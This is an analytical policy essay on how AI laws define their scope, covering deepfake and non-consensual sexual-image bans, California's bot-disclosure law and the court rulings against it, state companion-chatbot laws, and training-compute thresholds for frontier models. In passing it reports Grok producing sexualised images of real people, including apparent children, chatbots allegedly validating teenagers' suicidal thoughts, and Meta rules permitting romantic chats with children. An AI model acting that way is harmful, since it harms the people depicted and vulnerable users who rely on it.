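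The Act requires that a forgery be indistinguishable from an authentic picture to a reasonable person, a test better suited to deception than to humiliation. DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, put a small "fake" mark on the images that paying customers received. A publisher could argue that such a mark makes an image fail the test, though a court might disagree. The crime is publishing, so the Act does not punish someone for building an app like DeepNude or for making an image and keeping it.

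From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, often by putting them in bikinis or transparent clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, and it did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

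The Take It Down Act defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct, so it would cover a realistic fake nude but probably not a fake picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini. It is also unclear who "knowingly" publishes an image when a user types the request and the chatbot's own account posts the result. The duty to remove images did not apply until May 2026, after the scandal.

None of the eight bans in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 dealt with sexual images. The Commission's guidelines list sexually explicit deepfakes among the crimes the manipulation bans may help to prevent. But those bans apply only if a system distorts someone's behaviour, and a fake nude can harm the woman it shows without changing what anybody decides. A separate EU directive of 2024 requires member states to criminalise sharing fakes that show people in "sexually explicit activities". That wording fits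 the face-swapped pornography of 2019 better than a fake picture of someone in a bikini.

The Commission first responded to Grok by opening an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, without relying on any of these definitions. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create, and that duty applied however X's users had altered the pictures. The European Parliament and the member states' governments also backed a new ban in the AI Act, this time written around a misuse that had already affected a great many people. It would cover systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and negotiators provisionally agreed on such a ban in May 2026.

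### California's bot law

California's law on bots, in force since July 2019, followed the discovery that Russian accounts had posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. It defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". The law prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

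The definition does not cover much of the operation that made such accounts famous, because people wrote many of the posts themselves. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg employed hundreds of people, many of whom posted under invented American names.

Accounts that mix automated and human posts are harder to classify. Suppose software writes and sends 80 of an account's 100 daily messages and an employee writes the other 20. The law gives no percentage, but 80% is hard to describe as "substantially all", so the account's operator probably doesn't have to disclose the software. If the employee instead approves each of 100 messages drafted by a language model, all of them are arguably the result of a person. In both cases, someone who argues with the account about an election is reading replies written mostly or almost entirely by software.

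The law also barely applies to chatbots that people open knowingly. A user who starts a conversation with ChatGPT is not misled about its identity, so the chatbot can give her false information about a product or a candidate without breaking this law. California has since written separate disclosure duties for companion chatbots. Under the EU AI Act's simpler disclosure rule, providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty does not depend on intent or on how much of an account is automated.

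An earlier draft of the California law required disclosure from a much wider range of bots and made platforms act on users' reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the draft would burden harmless bots used for art or satire, and that people accused of being bots might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. Legislators then added the conditions about deception and removed the platforms' duties.

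### Narrow bans in court

Free speech is the strongest reason to keep such bans narrow, at least in the United States, where even lies have some constitutional protection. California encountered this limit when it legislated beyond its 2019 election law.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody ad in which an altered version of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills introduced earlier that year. According to the California Legislature's summary, AB 2839 extended the ban on deceptive election content from 60 to 120 days before an election, and in some cases to 60 days afterwards. It also let anyone who received such content sue, a right the 2019 law had given only to the candidate. Satire was no longer fully exempt and had to be labeled. The other bill, AB 2655, required large platforms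 to remove or label deceptive election content.

Kohls sued, and within weeks Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024). In August 2025 he ruled against both laws. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post (Daily Journal, *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*, 2025). He also found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, writing that "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (The Washington Times, 2025).

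This law was too broad because it was written around the archetype. Few viewers were likely to mistake Kohls's video for a real Harris ad, and American courts give political parody some of their strongest protection. In *Court Enjoins California’s Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It’s Unconstitutional Censorship*, Goldman (2024) found that AB 2655 targeted content in the same overbroad and vague way.

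The rulings did not strike down the narrower 2019 law, which legislators had extended until January 2027, but that does not show the law is constitutional. When legislators debated it, Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school, argued that it was constitutional because it punished only knowing or reckless falsehoods of the kind that defamation law already covers. Newspaper publishers replied that in 2016 an appeals court had struck down an Ohio law against knowingly false campaign statements. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that Mendez seemed sceptical of restricting "even knowing falsehoods" in campaigns.

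Laws on sexual images are probably easier to defend in court. The highest courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld bans on sharing real intimate pictures without consent, largely because the bans protect privacy, though a fake raises a somewhat different privacy question. The Take It Down Act also avoids the conflict with Section 230 that defeated AB 2655, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute.

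A narrow ban may also deter the worst conduct, particularly if the penalty is heavy and the line is clear. It is hard to tell whether the EU's ban on subliminal manipulation has deterred anyone, because there is little sign that anyone was using such techniques as playing inaudible sounds to truck drivers. The line is also not always clear. A company can check whether an ad will run within 60 days of an election, but it may need a lawyer to judge whether two social contexts are "unrelated".

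Free speech also justifies some narrow conditions much better than others. Requiring proof that a person knew a recording was false protects people who share it by mistake, and exempting satire protects jokes about politicians. The Texas law's limit to video serves neither purpose. A cloned voice telling people not to vote is no more valuable as speech than a video with the same message, so Texas could cover audio too and still require intent to deceive.

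## Companion chatbots: definitions by type of product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His parents alleged that the chatbot had groomed him sexually. The family settled with the company in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that he started using ChatGPT, a general assistant, for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

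Character.AI offers chatbots as companions, while OpenAI mostly markets ChatGPT, the chatbot Raine used, as a tool. State laws on "companion chatbots" define a type of product, and whether each law covers chatbots like ChatGPT depends on the wording of its definition.

General assistants account for much of the alleged harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 1988* (2026), lists 18 cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. Five involved products built for companionship or role-play, such as Character.AI and Nomi, and the other 13 involved ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The list is incomplete, and ChatGPT has so many users that it would probably appear often even if it were safer than the companion apps. But a law that left out general assistants would miss most of these cases. By September 2026, plaintiffs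 had filed at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

### New York's first definition

New York passed its first companion law in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued. Companies that offer an AI companion must tell users that they are talking to software, and must have a protocol for responding when a user discusses suicide. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing all of the following:

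- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt
- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user

A role-play app whose characters remember the user and ask without prompting whether he is lonely meets every condition. A general assistant may also remember him and discuss his break-up for hours, but if it asks about feelings only when he has raised them, it arguably fails the condition about unprompted questions. A company could keep its assistant outside the law by stopping it from asking unprompted questions about feelings, even if it still discussed a user's suicidal thoughts with him every night.

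The law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company's description of its product is therefore part of the legal test, much as Tesla's description of its driving software was. OpenAI might struggle to use this exclusion because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and said it can "act like a friend".

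### California and the broader state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to sustain a relationship across several conversations. The system need not have been designed to meet those needs, so the California committee wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots".

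California's exclusion for productivity tools is also narrower than New York's. It applies to a bot that is "used only" for customer service, productivity or a few similar purposes. An assistant that some people use for spreadsheets and others use as a confidant does not qualify for the exclusion, whatever its advertisements emphasise.

The law's definition of a platform could still exclude some assistants. The law places its duties on the operator of a "companion chatbot platform", which it defines as a platform where users can engage with companion chatbots, in the plural. Under the committee's analysis, this covers only platforms that offer several chatbots. OpenAI would probably still be covered, because ChatGPT has a store of customised versions, but a company with a single assistant might not be. A court could reject the committee's reading, since California's codes generally treat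 the plural as including the singular.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of the laws cover bots with human-like features that sustain relationships. Five states, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, use broader language about simulating human conversation. For example, *Legislative Bill 525* (Nebraska Legislature, 2026) covers publicly available software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". A bot can meet this definition without having a memory or a personality, or showing any interest in the user's feelings. The definition probably covers general assistants too. A developer might argue that its assistant primarily writes code and answers questions, but the assistant does both by conversing.

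New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is broader still. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural-language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", whether or not it offers companionship.

The 2026 law restricts the companion-like behaviour that the 2025 law used to define which chatbots it covered. From January 2027, companies may not give minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features. These include suggesting that it has human emotions, flattering the user, encouraging secrecy, promoting suicide and asking unprompted emotional questions. An assistant that never asked such questions could escape regulation under the 2025 law, but the 2026 law covers it and requires its operator to make sure that it does not ask them of children.

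The table applies four of these definitions to a role-play app and to a general assistant. The assistant remembers earlier chats, answers warmly and discusses feelings when the user brings them up. Its developer markets it for work and study.

| Law | Role-play app | General assistant in its own app | The same assistant inside a social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
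| California, SB 243 | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Nebraska, 2026 | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| New York, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### How many people treat an assistant as a companion

Some people use chatbots for purposes other than those the products are marketed for. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, an app marketed as an emotional companion. All of them used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. The researchers also interviewed 30 heavy users. As expected, people used ChatGPT more for practical tasks and Replika more for emotional ones, but some confided in ChatGPT and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Users of both described deep attachments to their chatbots, though they did not regard them as people.

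The survey cannot show how common this is, because it covered heavy users recruited partly from online groups devoted to the two chatbots. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion.

Studies of what people type suggest a much smaller figure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that 1.9% of messages in a large sample of conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games and role-play. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its Claude chatbot were about emotional support or personal advice, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

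A small share of messages can involve many people. When the OpenAI study appeared, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% was about 342 million messages. If each sender wrote ten such messages a week, there would be about 34 million senders, or 5% of all users. Replika had just over 30 million total users by August 2024, probably including many who had stopped using it.

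The share of users who confide in an assistant is usually larger than the share of messages in which they do so, because the same people also ask it for recipes and help with homework. If someone sends 50 messages a week and two are about feeling lonely, that person counts as one user who confides in the assistant, but only two of their 50 messages count. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, then about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, compared with 0.03% of messages.

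Counting messages by topic can also miss companionship. If a student chats about algebra every evening with an assistant he thinks of as a friend, a classifier will label the messages as schoolwork. The OpenAI study left out users who said they were under 18, although protecting minors is the main purpose of most of these laws.

The evidence on teenagers comes mostly from surveys. Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily, according to figures from Minnesota's attorney general cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those answers depend on whether a teenager who confides in ChatGPT thinks of it as a companion. Healthier Colorado (2026), a campaign group, cites a nationally representative study in JAMA Network Open that found millions of young Americans had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

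These figures show that a definition limited to products marketed as companions would leave out many people who use other chatbots as companions. They don't measure harm. Many people value a listener that is always available and never judges them, and most of these conversations are probably harmless.

### Chatbots inside other products

The broad definitions of 2026 included an exclusion that removes some of the most widely used chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in six states with a law Oregon passed in March 2026. All six closely resembled Oregon's law, but all except Georgia's added an exclusion for chatbots housed within another service. Nebraska's version, now law, excludes a feature within another application that is not itself a conversational AI service. Idaho's act has a similar exclusion.

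Under this wording, coverage depends on where a user opens the chatbot. Nebraska's law would cover Gemini's own app but not Gemini inside Gmail. It would not cover Meta's assistant when a teenager talks to it in Instagram or WhatsApp, even if the conversation were identical to one in a stand-alone app. Chatbots inside social networks are not obviously safer than stand-alone ones. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it.

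Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, according to Transformer, and a Google representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* reported that Google's representatives also backed the proposal at a Nebraska hearing where nobody spoke against it. That bill seemed unlikely to get out of committee, but in April 2026 the legislature passed a chatbot act with the carve-out as part of a bill on farmers' data.

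NPR found that the technology industry had heavy input into many of the state bills, and concluded that some of the resulting laws exempt a majority of the most popular chatbots. Nebraska's text does not support so strong a claim. It exempts chatbots that are a feature of another product, and ChatGPT's app is not, so the exemption would not apply to it.

Lobbying explains this gap better than the other two possible causes, the archetype and later technology. The technology was not new, because companies had already built assistants into search, email and social media by early 2026. Oregon's law had no such exclusion, so legislators in the other states were working from a model that someone had narrowed. But similar wording does not prove who wrote it, and legislators may have had their own reason for the exclusion, such as not wanting to require a suicide protocol for a writing aid in a word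 processor.

A Colorado Senate committee found a way to protect writing aids without exempting social networks. In May 2026 it adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, which excluded an embedded feature only if its developer had not designed it to simulate emotional companionship or encourage dependence. The exclusion did not cover features of social media platforms. The wish to protect writing aids therefore cannot justify the wider exemption.

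The origin of New York's 2025 definition is less certain. An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767*, described a companion as simulating social interaction by remembering users, asking questions, giving advice and discussing personal well-being. General assistants do all of that. The enacted text instead requires unprompted emotional questions, which fits Character.AI much better than it fits general assistants. A legislator thinking of the Setzer case, the best known at the time, may have chosen the narrower wording.

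Companies have since used New York's definition to argue for narrower laws elsewhere. In 2026 the California Broadband & Video Association asked California legislators to adopt it in a new bill on users in crisis, arguing that this would separate "higher-risk AI companions from standard productivity or information tools". The association relied on the archetype of the romantic chatbot to make a narrow definition sound like common sense. The committee analysis that printed its request also lists 13 cases involving general assistants.

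Companies do not always get the wording they want. New York's 2026 law came from a state senator working with the attorney general and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Legislators passed it even though CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had objected that the bill ignored the state's existing companion law.

### Tutors and other ordinary tools

The industry's main objection is that a broad definition covers almost every AI product. In 2025 California legislators considered a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, wrote that "you'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying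 Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, counted more than two dozen advertisements attacking the bill from a coalition of start-ups and investors, which warned in some of them that it would "hurt classrooms". The Chamber of Progress and TechNet, another trade group, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, though that included lobbying on many other bills.

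Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, warning that it could amount to a total ban on minors' use of such tools. He signed SB 243, which several trade groups had come to support after legislators removed its requirement for outside audits and exempted some video games and smart speakers. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that SB 243 might still cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants.

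Exemptions answer the objection well for customer service but less well for education. California, Nebraska and New York all exclude a bot that only helps a shop's customers with their orders, although New York's 2026 law does so only if the bot cannot discuss anything else. Nebraska also excludes software designed for "a narrow and discrete topic", which should cover an algebra tutor. California has no exemption for teaching, so a tutor falls outside SB 243 only if it cannot meet a student's social needs or if a court counts tutoring as productivity.

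New York's 2026 law is the strictest for tutoring chatbots. It exempts chatbots offered solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance, again only if they cannot respond on other topics. Teaching does not clearly fit any of those purposes. A tutor built on a language model will also often respond if a student mentions a bad day, because developers find it difficult to block every other subject reliably.

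A covered tutor could then break the law in harmless ways, such as implying a professional relationship by calling itself the student's tutor, or giving a personal opinion when a student asks which of two poems it prefers. The law also forbids using health or personal information that a child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier disclosure to warn her. Justine Gluck of the same group said the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

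How much this over-inclusion matters depends on the duties attached to the definition. Under SB 243, the maker of a covered tutor mainly needs a suicide protocol, a warning that the product may not suit some minors, and regular reminders to known minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. Those duties are easy to meet, and they make sense for a tutor because a student might well confide in one. In New York, a company faces penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and must treat every user as a child until it has checked their age. The industry's objection is therefore weak against California's definition and much stronger against New York's second one, because New York combined a very broad definition with strict and vaguely worded prohibitions.

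Light duties may not prevent much harm, however. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide in October 2025, and his family alleges that Gemini drew him into a delusional relationship. Google said Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. If both companies are right, a law that required only a referral would have changed little in either case. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further by requiring companies to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

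Governments can also act without deciding whether a product is a companion. Laws on catastrophic AI risk set thresholds that a single death never reaches, but consumer protection law has no such threshold. In October 2026, eight states used it to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

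## Training-compute thresholds for frontier models

Laws on the most capable AI models mostly classify a model by how much arithmetic a company used to train it, rather than by what a product is for or how people use it. The EU AI Act's presumption of "systemic risk" begins at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

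Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A single chip would therefore need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running thousands of chips together.

The typical example is one enormous training run that produces one dangerous model, which the company then releases. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes training that depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". He therefore thought governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, using ideas borrowed from the control of nuclear material. He said his proposals assumed that more training compute would keep producing better models,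 and that significant improvements in algorithms or distributed training would make the proposals much less compelling.

### Four laws and their thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against attack |
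| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident |

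The US order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The European Commission uses the same figure as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all, and therefore subject to lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

A company can contest the EU's presumption that its model poses systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or once it can reasonably foresee this. The provider may then submit evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must carry out the duties for systemic-risk models while the Commission decides. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access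 to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban on systems that make sexual images without consent that negotiators had agreed in May. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists delays to the duties on many high-risk systems. The compute threshold stayed at 10²⁵ in the amended text, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

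Legislators had expected to revise that number. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

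California and New York add a test of company size. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", but it has the full set of duties only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York had first planned to measure spending instead, with a test of more than $5 million in compute costs for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A start-up that had spent $150 million on such models and sold nothing would have been a large developer under that test, but isn't one under the final law. The amendment that replaced the spending test also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

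At the federal level, the bill that defines deployment as release or access outside the developer's custody also uses 10²⁶.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Many developers don't publish their training compute. Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate it with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about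 four more. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the text, which is usually small by comparison.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

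6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing the model well above the EU's threshold.

The next table compares these two models with four others. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, as cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵.

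| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's line? | Above the states' line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Unclear |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

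GPT-5 may fall below the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53, even though Belfield expected in 2024 that government testing of frontier models would begin in earnest with a group of models that included it. OpenAI released GPT-5 seven weeks before the governor signed the law, and Epoch estimates that training it took only about two-thirds of the threshold amount of compute. The estimate could be wrong, and GPT-5 would exceed the threshold if the true figure were twice as high.

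Epoch's list has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have a numerical estimate above 10²⁶, though several others have no estimate. Epoch rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, and it found another 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ but could not confidently rule out.

Epoch inferred the training compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so an official using the method would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A developer knows its own figure, but a regulator looking for unreported models might have little other evidence.

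The counts have probably risen a good deal since then. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI projects more than 200 above 10²⁶ by 2030.

### Better algorithms and smaller copies

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, used less than a tenth of the training compute and, in DeepSeek's own tests, did better on most benchmarks. The EU's threshold covers the Llama model but not the DeepSeek one.

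This is partly because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ operations 15 to 40 months from now.

Extra compute may also bring smaller and smaller gains. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

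L = 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7. The predicted loss is 1.90 at 10²⁴ operations, 1.84 at 10²⁵ and 1.80 at 10²⁶, so two models on opposite sides of a legal line may differ little. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues expect models with small budgets to catch up with the leaders. They are less sure about models that learn from self-generated data or by trial and error. Among real models, they found that the gap between cheap models and the best ones had narrowed when they compared models by the price of running them, but a comparison by number of parameters was inconclusive.

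A company can also make a capable small model by distillation, which means training it on a large model's answers. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of answers, and a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on them. Generating the answers takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10²³ operations in total, and training the small model takes about 5 × 10²². The combined total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, even though training the large model may have taken well over the threshold.

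The EU has partly addressed this. A recital to the Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate training data, which in this example is the 8 × 10²³. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that a smaller variant counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from met the test.

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, New York's original law also covered smaller models with similar or equivalent capabilities if their compute cost more than $5 million. The final definition, as given in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, mentions only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

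Companies often fine-tune another developer's model, which means training it a little more. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which alone exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original compute. But they cite research in which improvements made after the main training run had as much effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

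New York's law does not cover a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that builds an agent on another developer's model may therefore have no duty under the law, even if it adds most of what makes the agent dangerous.

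### Compute spent on answering

Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more inference compute, the arithmetic a model does each time it answers or acts. Suppose a model writes a working program in 20% of its attempts, and an automatic test identifies the attempts that work. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them will include at least one working program 98.8% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). Those 20 attempts take 20 times as much inference compute as one, but the model's training compute does not change.

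AI systems can perform better when they use more computation to produce an answer. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, was much stronger when it searched through possible moves than when its network simply picked one. Today's reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch estimates that o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and that the older GPT-4o was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵. By OpenAI's figures, o1-mini scored 70% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPT-4o scored about 12%.

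Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The actual reduction probably varies a lot from task to task. The California and New York definitions, which Ansari's comparison leaves out, also count only training compute.

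Once a model is above the EU's training-compute threshold, its provider must assess systemic risks that may stem from its use as well as its development. But no amount of inference compute will by itself bring a model above the threshold.

Counting inference compute would be harder than counting training compute. A training run is one planned event, whereas a popular model answers a stream of requests through many companies' products, and monitoring those requests raises privacy problems. A distributed training run, which is spread across many sites, still exceeds the legal threshold, but Rahman concludes that the authorities might not discover it.

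### Models that the developer keeps to itself

A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The EU Act's rules on general-purpose models apply only once a model is placed on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A company that trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and uses it only to speed up its own research may therefore have none of the duties in the table. The Act's separate rules on AI systems may still apply, and Ansari cites research concluding that they cover in-house systems with only narrow exceptions.

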